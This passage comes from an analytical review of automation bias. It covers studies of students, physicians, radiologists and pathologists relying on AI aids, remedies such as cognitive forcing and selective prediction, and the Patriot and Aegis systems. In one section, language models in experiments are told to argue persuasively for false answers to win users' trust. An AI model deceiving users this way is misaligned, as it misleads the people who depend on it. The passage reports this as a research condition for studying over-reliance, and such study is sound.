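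In the longer sessions, the early failure also lowered the students' stated trust, which took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. The effect on their checking lasted longer, and they continued to open about 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had not seen a failure. The participants in the conversations, by contrast, had expressed doubts but not acted on them. One reason for the difference may be that the Berlin students could open a reading when they had doubts, while someone in doubt about a physics puzzle could only think harder.

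Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, even though five of them had opened all the readings they needed to detect the error. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. If seeing the aid fail makes people check more often but not more attentively, some commission errors will remain.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Given the evidence above, this seems right about warnings but too pessimistic about training in which people see the aid fail.

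### How far the conversations resemble ordinary use

The experiments with language models used an extreme contrast between an adviser that is always right and one that is always wrong. Few people have an adviser as bad as the second. Four outcomes are enough to tell these two apart, but too few to distinguish two ordinary advisers. An adviser that is right 90% of the time gets four cases in a row right about 66% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time does so about 41% of the time, so four successes are weak evidence of which one a person has.

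The feedback also came immediately, covered every question and had the experimenters' authority, a combination that is rare at work. Auditing a sample of cases would fall somewhere between the two conditions Jones and colleagues compared, and their results don't show how much of the benefit would remain.

Three of the four experiments used psychology students at one American university, and none paid for correct answers. Better pay might have made people more careful, but it reduced reliance on a language model only a little in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The conversations in Experiment 1 lasted just over a minute on average, and participants had all five in one session, while many people use the same chatbot for years.

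The instructions to the models probably made false answers more persuasive than accidental errors would be. A model that errs by accident may add a caveat or change its answer when the user asks again, whereas these models had to defend their answers and win the user's trust. Even so, across all the experiments, they gave up their position in 8% of the conversations in which they had to argue for a false answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. One question asked when a jar would be half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills it on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, and when GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded about half the time.

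### Whether missing feedback creates over-reliance or preserves it

If missing feedback created over-reliance, people would begin cautiously and rely on the adviser more with each uncorrected answer. In the conversations without feedback, reliance mostly did not rise. The one exception was in Experiment 3, where the always-right adviser became more persuasive over the first four conversations. But there were few cases by the fourth conversation, and the same group switched only 38% of the time on the last question.

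The evidence fits better with the idea that missing feedback preserves the reliance people start with. Participants readily accepted the adviser's answers in the first conversation. Those who saw its errors then relied on it less, while those who did not kept relying on it as much as before.

Much of that starting reliance seems to have come from the conversation rather than from a general trust in AI. In the feedback groups of Experiment 3, where the first hint came openly from an AI assistant, about 30% of participants who disagreed with it switched to its answer. In the first conversation, 61% to 74% switched without having been told that the adviser was an AI. Missing feedback may therefore preserve people's readiness to accept a well-argued answer more than it preserves any belief about machines.

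These experiments can't show where that readiness came from. By 2025, many of the students had probably used chatbots for some time, mostly without finding out which answers were wrong. If they took the absence of complaints as a sign of accuracy, several years of missing feedback could have created the trust that five conversations then failed to change. To find out, researchers would have to follow people for months after they start using an unfamiliar aid, and give only some of them feedback.

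It is also doubtful whether the result should be called over-reliance. Participants without feedback had almost no way to tell the adviser that was never right from the one that was always right, and their own answers were little better than guesses, so following an adviser that sounded knowledgeable was reasonable. Feedback would have given them a reason to stop following the one that was never right. Whoever designs the work without feedback is then more responsible for the errors than the person who accepts the advice.

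## Whether trained professionals show the bias in their own work

Most of the experiments so far used students or online workers, who often knew little about the subject and had little at stake. Professionals know more, and their mistakes can hurt people, so they should hardly show the bias if over-reliance came only from ignorance or indifference. In line with this, Ziadeh and Knoche found much weaker evidence of the bias when experts worked on realistic tasks.

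Different explanations of automation bias lead to different expectations about professionals. If people follow an aid to avoid effort, expertise should make checking easier, but a busy doctor still has a reason to skip it. If reliance is a sensible trade-off, professionals should check more when the stakes are higher. If missing feedback causes the bias, years of practice will help little in jobs where people seldom learn how their cases turned out. If people have no general preference for machine advice, experts may well reject good advice because they trust their own judgment more. Medicine has the most evidence on these points, although much of it comes from simulated cases.

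### Prescribing with faulty alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* examined both omission and commission errors in an experiment with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. The students entered a new patient's medicines into hospital software, a job that junior doctors do.

Each student worked through nine invented patient cases. In each case, one of the listed medicines was dangerous for the patient and the others were safe. The software gave correct alerts in three cases and no alerts in another three. In the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Students could open a standard drug reference at any time and had instructions to always check the alerts against it.

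| Software | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out a safe medicine | Both errors, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% | 7.4% | 56.5 |
| Correct alerts | 8.3% | 5.3% | 13.6 |
| Wrong alerts | 77.8% | 64.3% | 142.1 |

With the wrong alerts, omission errors were more common than commission errors, but the students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines even without software. Compared with having no alerts, the faulty software raised the rate of omission errors by 29 percentage points and the rate of commission errors by 57, so its larger effect was to make students leave out medicines that the patients needed.

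The net effect depends on how often the software fails. If students reacted the same way at any failure rate, the software would reduce these errors as long as it was wrong in fewer than about a third of cases. At a 10% failure rate, they would make about 26 errors per 100 cases instead of 56. That assumption is doubtful because people tend to check a more reliable aid less, so each failure could do more harm than it did in the experiment.

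Only seven of the 120 students had any training in electronic prescribing, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as fair or worse. The researchers warn against applying the results to experienced prescribers.

### Physicians with a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 registered physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

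Physicians given the error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed ones. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the other three was about 29 points.

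This gap probably combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice, because the comparison group had correct advice and no group worked without the model. In the prescribing experiment, students missed the dangerous medicine about 70 points more often with wrong alerts than with correct ones, but only 29 points more often than with no alerts, so more than half of the gap came from missing the benefit of correct alerts. The trial is good evidence that physicians accept some wrong advice even when they have had training and are free to ignore it, but it can't show whether the model left them better or worse off overall.

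A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did have an unaided baseline. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes it, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline, while correct advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.)

A trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, comes closer to measuring a net effect. Some physicians had a language model alongside their usual resources, and others had only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the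 physicians who worked without it.

These physicians therefore missed most of the possible gain, which looks like under-reliance. It is unclear from the scores whether they read good answers and rejected them or failed to get good answers from the model. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited in the trade magazine Medical Economics, similarly found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone. These findings are consistent with the trial in Pakistan, because a physician can reject much good advice and still accept some bad advice.

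### Tissue samples and knee scans

The participants in the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues were much more experienced. Of the 28 experts, 15 had worked in the field for over 15 years. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, a routine task that helps to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In half of each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image. The AI was a real system that made substantial errors on about half of the images.

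To count negative consultations, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 aided readings, the experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold. Of these changes, 38 made a correct answer wrong (the 7% rate) and 29 corrected a mistake, a net loss of nine correct answers.

Yet their estimates became more accurate on average. With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under time pressure. Both results can be true because a change from 24% to 26% crosses the threshold, while a much larger improvement from 90% to 60% does not. A laboratory deciding whether to run the test would care more about which side of the threshold an estimate falls on.

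The experts gave up a correct answer 19 times under time pressure and 19 times without it. In those cases, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes the bias more severe. This is weak evidence, because the errors varied so widely that a difference of eight points between two sets of 19 could easily be chance. The reliance data are more convincing. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI to 1 for adopting its estimate, the experts averaged 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference.

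Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because tumour percentages are hard to judge by eye and no group repeated the task without it.

AI had a much clearer benefit in a study of knee scans by Wang and colleagues, described in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* (Spichak, 2024). When 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on MRI images, their accuracy rose from 87.2% without AI to 96.4% with it. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

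With the aid, mistakes fell from about 13 to fewer than four in every 100 readings. Bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two per 100 readings. Even if the AI caused all of the bias-related mistakes, it prevented about 11 others. The share attributed to bias would also rise if the aid got better at preventing every other kind of mistake, so it is a poor measure of whether clinicians should rely on the aid less.

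### Counting the same evidence twice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that seeing an AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average. The 227 radiologists used chest X-rays from 324 past cases to judge how likely patients were to have various conditions. Sometimes they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

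When the professionals could see the AI's prediction, the average distance between their estimate and the AI's shrank by 18%. They also took about 4% longer per patient, so they were not using the AI to save effort. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a very low probability of disease but got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

Chen and colleagues proved that when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, even an uncertain prediction should not make a rational person's decisions worse on average. The radiologists must therefore have misjudged the value of the AI's prediction.

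Agarwal and colleagues describe their reasoning with an equation that can be written as

log-odds after seeing the AI = *b* × evidence from the AI + *d* × log-odds from one's own reading.

The odds are the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease, and *b* and *d* are weights. A perfect reasoner sets both to 1 and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave their own reading a weight close to 1 and gave the AI a lower weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's signal as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

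A hypothetical example illustrates this second error. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of infection at 40%. The AI also estimates 40%, based on the same shadow, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence, she reasons that it raised the odds from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, and multiplies her own odds by six as well. This counts the shadow twice and raises her estimate to 80%.

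The table also shows the effect of giving the AI only half weight (*b* = 0.5). In the second row, the AI's estimate comes entirely from details she had not used.

| AI's estimate | Based on | Her estimate should go from 40% to | If she assumes independence | If she also gives the AI half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | The same shadow | 40% | 80% | 62% |
| 1% | Other details | 6% | 6% | 17% |

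She gives the AI too much weight in some cases and too little in others. In the first row, she moves too far even at half weight, because she should not have moved at all. In the second, she moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues show that underweighting alone would still leave radiologists better off with the AI than without it, so the losses come from the double counting.

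If she orders further tests whenever her estimate is above 50%, the shadow in the first row would now lead her to test a healthy patient she would not otherwise have tested. A researcher who saw only the changed decision would record a negative consultation and might call it automation bias, even though she gives the AI's evidence less weight than her own.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found automation neglect. One reservation about the radiology results is that the "correct" answers were the pooled judgements of five chest specialists. The findings held up under several other definitions of a correct answer, but all of these also relied on radiologists' opinions.

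### Experience in the task

The largest differences between beginners and experts come from a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

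| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones. Even so, the very experienced group scored about 37 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones. As in the trial in Pakistan, there is no comparison with unaided work here, so part of that drop comes from losing the help of correct advice.

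Rosbach and colleagues also found that reliance fell with experience, by 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale for each step up in a four-step measure of years worked, though only two participants were in the lowest group. The scale measures movement towards the AI's answer whether that answer was right or wrong, so lower reliance does not necessarily mean that the more experienced pathologists were better at judging when to rely on it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. This is consistent with the finding that the West Point cadets made wrong switches at a lower rate than the public.

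Experts can also make worse decisions by being too sceptical of AI. According to an essay summarised by Medical Economics, highly trained people, including physicians, are the most likely to override algorithms. Alex Moehring, one of the radiology researchers, suggested in an interview with Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that years of reading X-rays had taught the radiologists how much weight to give their own impressions but not the AI's. In another of Moehring's experiments, fact-checkers sometimes overruled an AI that was 95% sure, mainly because they overrated their own information.

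Expertise in a task therefore seems to protect people against some wrong advice but not to make them good at using an aid. That is a separate skill, and even people with long experience in a profession may be new to it.

### Experience with the aid

Few of these studies measured how long people had used AI. In Agarwal's study, about 60% of the radiologists had worked with AI tools before, and all the radiologists looked at 50 sample X-rays with the AI's predictions before they started. They would have seen what the predictions looked like, but not necessarily which ones were wrong.

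The best record of professionals getting used to an aid comes from a US hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists after the system introduced AI software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate stayed roughly stable. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

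This drop could come from learning, if the radiologists discovered that the flags were usually right, or from automation bias, if they stopped examining the flags closely. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that fear of liability could lead radiologists to agree with a positive flag whatever they think of it. The records don't include an independent correct answer for each scan, so they can't show which explanation is right. The overall share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed after the software arrived (10.1% before, 10.3% after), so there is no sign that radiologists began accepting large numbers of false alarms. But the mix of patients also changed, with many more scans coming from emergency departments.

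By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the aid's flags, while the most sceptical 5% rejected about half or more. Their behaviour should have become more alike if they had all learned the aid's true error rate. These yearly figures are noisy, though, because the median radiologist read only about five such scans a month. That would produce around seven flags a year, so three or four rejections would be enough to put someone among the sceptics.

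Years since medical school had no clear relationship with agreement in this hospital system. Radiologists more than 20 years out of medical school confirmed 80.6% of flags, and those six to ten years out confirmed 87.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Long use of an aid may also weaken the skills needed to judge it, as the fall in unaided detection among the Polish colonoscopy doctors suggests. A study that tracked only how often doctors agreed with the aid could not show whether they had come to know it better or had become less able to work without it.

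### How often professionals learn the outcome

None of these studies recorded how often the participants normally find out whether they were right. The available evidence suggests that such feedback is irregular in medical imaging. Agarwal and colleagues point out that most chest conditions have no definitive test. For instance, apart from imaging, only surgery or an autopsy can confirm an enlarged heart. Where a test does exist, doctors decide whether to order it based partly on the radiologist's report, so a patient the radiologist wrongly clears may never be tested.

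In the embolism study, 3.8% of patients whose first scan went through the AI had another within 30 days. The share of cases in which radiologists learned whether they had been right could be higher or lower, because they may have heard about some patients from colleagues or other tests, and the original radiologist may never have seen the second scan. Even a second scan may not show whether the first diagnosis was right. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, 54% of the follow-up scans showed no clot according to both radiologist and AI. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have cleared the clot in the meantime.

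Feedback can make a pathologist's error look like a success. If a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells in a sample, the laboratory may run a genetic test on it even though it contains too little tumour DNA. The test can then miss a mutation and give a false negative, which looks the same as a true negative.

Long experience in these jobs can therefore include thousands of cases without a known answer. The radiologists in Agarwal's study still weighed their own evidence roughly correctly, which is somewhat surprising. They may have learned this as trainees, when senior colleagues corrected them, whereas no one corrected their use of an AI.

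### From the laboratory to the hospital

The rate of automation bias measured in an experiment cannot be assumed to apply in a hospital, because researchers decide how often the aid fails. In the prescribing experiment, the software was wrong for half of the patients with alerts, and in the Pakistani trial ChatGPT's advice was wrong in half of the cases for one group. A hospital would not keep using an aid that failed so often.

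Laboratory experiments give a better idea of what happens once the aid has failed, at least when they include an unaided comparison. But doctors treating real patients can also order another test or ask a colleague, which most experiments do not allow.

The low stakes of an experiment may matter less than expected. Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy, and it made no significant difference. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who had diagnosed the same patients in clinical practice.

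The order of information could matter more. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own opinion. In the embolism study, the alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so an experiment that shows the advice first could overstate deference in a hospital like that one.

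Evidence from patient care is scarce, but some of it shows harm. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of these cases, and 10% of these cases led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Both figures are shares of the computer's mistakes, so they don't show how often the problem arises among all heart tracings. They also don't show how many of the clinicians would have misread the same tracing without the computer.

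## Which remedies work and what that says about the causes

Each explanation of automation bias implies a different remedy, so testing a remedy is also a rough test of the explanation behind it.

| If the cause is that | It should help to | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| People stop checking | Make them think before they see the advice, make checks easier or hold them accountable | Fewer people follow wrong advice, but many still do, and overall accuracy may not improve |
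| People rely sensibly on what they believe about the aid | Tell them how accurate it is, overall or in each case | An overall figure changes how much people rely; confidence levels have mixed effects |
| People never learn the outcomes | Show them correct answers, for example by planting test cases | Feedback helps people tell good advisers from bad ones; the evidence for planted cases is indirect |
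| People have no general leaning towards machines | Change the task, the training and the organisation | A comparison of two missile systems fits, but it rests on a handful of incidents |

Which remedies work is only rough evidence about the causes, because the same remedy can work for more than one cause. A quicker way to check the advice should help both people who dislike effort and people who weigh effort sensibly. A remedy can also work without addressing the original cause. For example, a pause before the advice appears might help someone who relies too much on the aid only because nobody told them its error rate.

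### Thinking before the advice appears

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty judgement. These are examples of cognitive forcing, which makes people think at the moment of decision instead of teaching them beforehand to be careful. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with AI advice. Some participants answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice while a message said that the AI was processing the image, and still others saw it only if they clicked a button.

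The 199 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The researchers simulated the AI and made it recommend replacing the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the scored questions. For comparison, some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once, and some had no AI.

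| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing steps restored a little under half of the accuracy that participants had lost because of its advice. This gain of 19 points on a quarter of the questions should have raised overall accuracy by almost five points, but it rose by one. Participants must have done worse when the AI was right, and the averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to 67%.

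People without AI got roughly 40% of those questions right. The forcing steps therefore undid nearly half of the harm from wrong advice but only about a sixth of the benefit from right advice. People who simply ignored the AI more often, at random, would have lost the same fraction of both. (The figures are approximate, because the published averages come from a statistical model.)

The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than a pause. The researchers also excluded 49 of their 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing foods that were not on the plate, so the results describe people who were already making some effort.

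Buçinca and colleagues warn that users dislike the designs that protect them best, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first seems. Participants who trusted and preferred their interface tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. However, average trust and preference were not significantly lower with the forcing steps, and only the complexity rating clearly got worse.

In the same study, when the AI was wrong, a forcing step raised the share of fully correct answers, including the right replacement, from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the simpler choice of what to remove. Making people pause can get them to think, but it doesn't help much when they can't answer the question.

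That AI picked items from a list, but Ashktorab and colleagues later adapted cognitive forcing to text from a language model. Their 34 participants each completed eight tasks, answering questions about company policy with the source document at hand. The forcing steps, such as reading the document first or drafting an answer first, improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from statements the model had made up. A study this small could have missed a moderate effect.

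Drafting first also didn't make participants choose between their own answer and the model's, since they could add the model's text to their own. When they didn't have to draft first, they used more of the model's text. The researchers suspect they were making up for their earlier effort. If so, a forcing step on some tasks could increase reliance on the model in others.

Deciding before seeing the advice can't fully prevent automation bias. Most experiments on reliance require participants to do this, and many still follow wrong advice. The general practitioners in Goddard's study wrote their prescriptions before they saw the software's advice, but still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. Failing to think about the case first therefore explains only some of these errors.

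### Easier checks and accountability

Explanations were meant to help people notice when an AI is wrong, but they have mostly disappointed, as in the Bansal experiment. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that this is because people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain by it. Many explanations take as much effort to evaluate as the task itself, so they should not affect over-reliance. An explanation that makes the answer quicker to check should reduce it.

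In the earlier illustration, the aid is wrong in 5% of cases and a five-minute check saves four minutes on average, so a sensible user skips it. If a link to the exact paragraph cut the check to two minutes, checking would be worthwhile. The total loss over 1,000 cases would fall from 5,000 minutes to 3,000, with 2,000 spent on checks and 1,000 lost to errors that slip through.

The experiment with source citations fits this account. The electronic prescribing experiment, in which more complex tasks made no difference, fits it less well.

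Making errors worse for the user should have a similar effect to making checks easier. For the benefits officer described earlier, checking prevents an error in 8% of cases and takes five minutes each time. It is therefore worthwhile for the officer only if an uncaught error is as bad as losing more than about 63 minutes (5 divided by 0.08). The paperwork for an error takes 20 minutes, so a supervisor who asks about errors would have to make each one as unpleasant as losing about 43 more.

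Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy with students in 2000. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than those who did not. The other studies in Goddard's review gave mixed results.

Holding people accountable for errors doesn't teach them how reliable the aid is. If they catch more errors as a result, they must already have been able to do so, which means missing information can't be the whole cause. But this doesn't tell us whether they had been lazy or had relied on the aid sensibly, because someone who will have to answer for errors has good reason to check more.

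What people are held accountable for also matters. If radiologists expect to be blamed only for rejecting flags that prove correct, accountability gives them a reason to accept every flag.

### Stating accuracy and confidence

People do use information about an aid's overall accuracy, as Lu and Yin found in their second experiment.

But correct beliefs about a system's reliability can increase commission errors. The students in Skitka's study underestimated how reliable their monitor was, so knowing the true figure would have given them a reason to check less.

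An average also doesn't show which cases to doubt. A confidence level for each case could, if the aid reports lower confidence in the cases it gets wrong. In the earlier illustration, a user could then check only the unusual tenth of cases, which works better than checking everything or nothing.

Showing real users the AI's confidence has had mixed results. It helped in the research that Goddard reviewed. In the meal experiment, one comparison group saw the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this made no significant difference. Agarwal's radiologists saw the AI's uncertainty for every patient but combined it badly with their own.

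### Withholding doubtful predictions

An AI could also hide its doubtful predictions instead of labelling them, which is called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly evaluated it in simulations, which assume that people decide as well when a prediction is hidden as they would with no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states.

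Each clinician read descriptions of nine real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can each cause it, alone or together, so each patient required three treatment decisions. Clinicians assessed the first three patients without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each condition, calculated from X-rays, laboratory results and other data.

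The other 134 clinicians saw the same scores, but the researchers withheld all the wrong ones. They also withheld a few right ones, because no real system would identify its mistakes perfectly. The screen showed that the model "defers to you" in place of each withheld score. Clinicians first had to confirm they understood that this message did not mean the AI had predicted the condition was absent.

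The results below cover only the predictions that were candidates for withholding.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong scores eliminated the extra unnecessary treatment, but missed conditions stayed about as common as with wrong advice and significantly more common than without AI. The remaining gap in accuracy, 55% against 62%, could be due to chance. But accuracy counts both errors equally, so it may understate the harm, since Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them.

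They suggest that clinicians took the AI's silence for a "no", or that the conditions on the screen came to mind more easily than the hidden ones. A clinician who has just learned that heart failure is likely also has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness, and may look less hard for pneumonia. All of this fits the older idea that people treat silence from an aid as a cue, and the clinicians here seem to have done so even after confirming in writing that the silence meant nothing.

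The size of the rise is less certain, because the cases without AI always came first and tiredness may have added some errors to the later ones. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the two groups with AI from this problem. The study also tested selective prediction under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, while a real system would have to choose without them and would still show some of its confident mistakes.

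Experience with decision aids may reduce the problem. Among the 78 clinicians who had used one at work, withholding raised the rate of missed conditions by only two percentage points compared with no AI, while among the other 181 it raised the rate by 13 points. But the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to compare such groups formally.

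In an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation, Bondi and others found that withholding the AI's output reduced the harm from its wrong predictions. Participants saw either all of the output or none of it, so the problem may come from showing people only part of it.

### Planting cases with known answers

If users never learn the outcomes of real cases, an organisation can supply some cases whose outcomes it already knows. Airports do this in X-ray screening. Software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the scan of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and immediately reveals that the threat was artificial.

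This measures whether screeners notice threats. To measure reliance on an aid, the organisation also has to plant mistakes by the aid, such as a wrong recommendation or a known problem that it doesn't flag. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors for people who supervise AI agents too. A supervisor who missed one would take a break, move to another task or get more training.

Some users need to see the planted cases without advice, to show how many users would miss anyway. The organisation also needs test cases in which the aid is right, because otherwise a user who rejects all advice would get a perfect score.

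Individual scores are unreliable too. A person who catches 80% of planted errors in the long run will catch between 13 and 19 of 20 about 95% of the time, so two equally careful people can get very different scores.

Planting errors also changes how often the aid is wrong. Suppose it makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 real cases, and the organisation adds 50 planted ones. The error rate rises from 2% to 6.7%, just above the 6.25% at which a five-minute check becomes worthwhile in the earlier illustration. Users who respond sensibly will now check everything. On the real cases, they will spend 5,000 minutes to save 1,600. The test would record excellent vigilance, most of which the real aid doesn't warrant. (If a missed error could kill someone, the extra checks would of course be worth it.)

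The feedback can distort beliefs in the same way. If users learn the answer only when they meet a planted error, they see only failures. A user who expects 90% accuracy, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten past cases, will expect 45% after ten planted errors, even if the aid is right 98% of the time. Planting right and wrong advice in realistic proportions would avoid this, but it would take 500 test cases to include ten errors. It is simpler to keep planting only errors and also tell users the aid's real error rate.

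People who know about the tests may learn to spot them, perhaps from an image that looks pasted in, and then score well without getting better at catching real errors. Knowing that any case might be a test could also keep people alert. That is useful while the tests continue, but the scores will overstate how alert people would be without the tests.

Mitchell and colleagues have a related worry about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. They also point out that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews.

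The best indirect support for the proposal comes from experiments in which people got immediate feedback or experienced the aid's failures during training. In the Berlin training, experience with missed alarms did little to prepare people for wrong diagnoses, so a programme that plants only one kind of failure may leave people vulnerable to the other.

Even a successful trial would not prove that missing feedback caused the bias, because recording people's answers also makes them accountable. A better trial would record everyone's answers but tell only half the participants the results. Any difference between the groups would then come from the feedback.

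### The Patriot and Aegis missile systems

Two organisations can rely on similar machines in different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles, help sort friend from enemy, and can fire without a human decision unless an operator stops them.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because crews have very little time to react to a ballistic missile. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and left little room for judgement. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors worked to identify each contact, even when the system could do so automatically. A Navy training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty.

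The Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Two of them began with a misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues attribute this to the Army's guidance and training, and to Patriot's reputation after the 1991 Gulf War. A Defense Science Board review also found fault with the displays and software, so the organisation was not the only cause.

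The Navy's approach did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time and had been warned of an attack that weekend. This looks like under-reliance, but the crew seem to have misread the information under stress rather than decided to distrust it.

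The comparison is suggestive at best. The Navy manual dates from 1991, so its warnings may reflect what the Navy learned from the Vincennes rather than what that crew had been taught. The two services also face different threats. Nobody can say whose approach leads to fewer errors without a count of the decisions each got right.

Still, among people with similar equipment, some seem to have leaned toward trusting it and others toward distrusting it. Differences in training and procedure might explain this, but a general human preference for machines would not.

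### Awareness of the bias in EU law

The EU's AI Act relies on a milder remedy. It requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in education, asylum decisions and credit scoring. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that helps overseers stay aware that they may follow the output automatically or too readily. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it.

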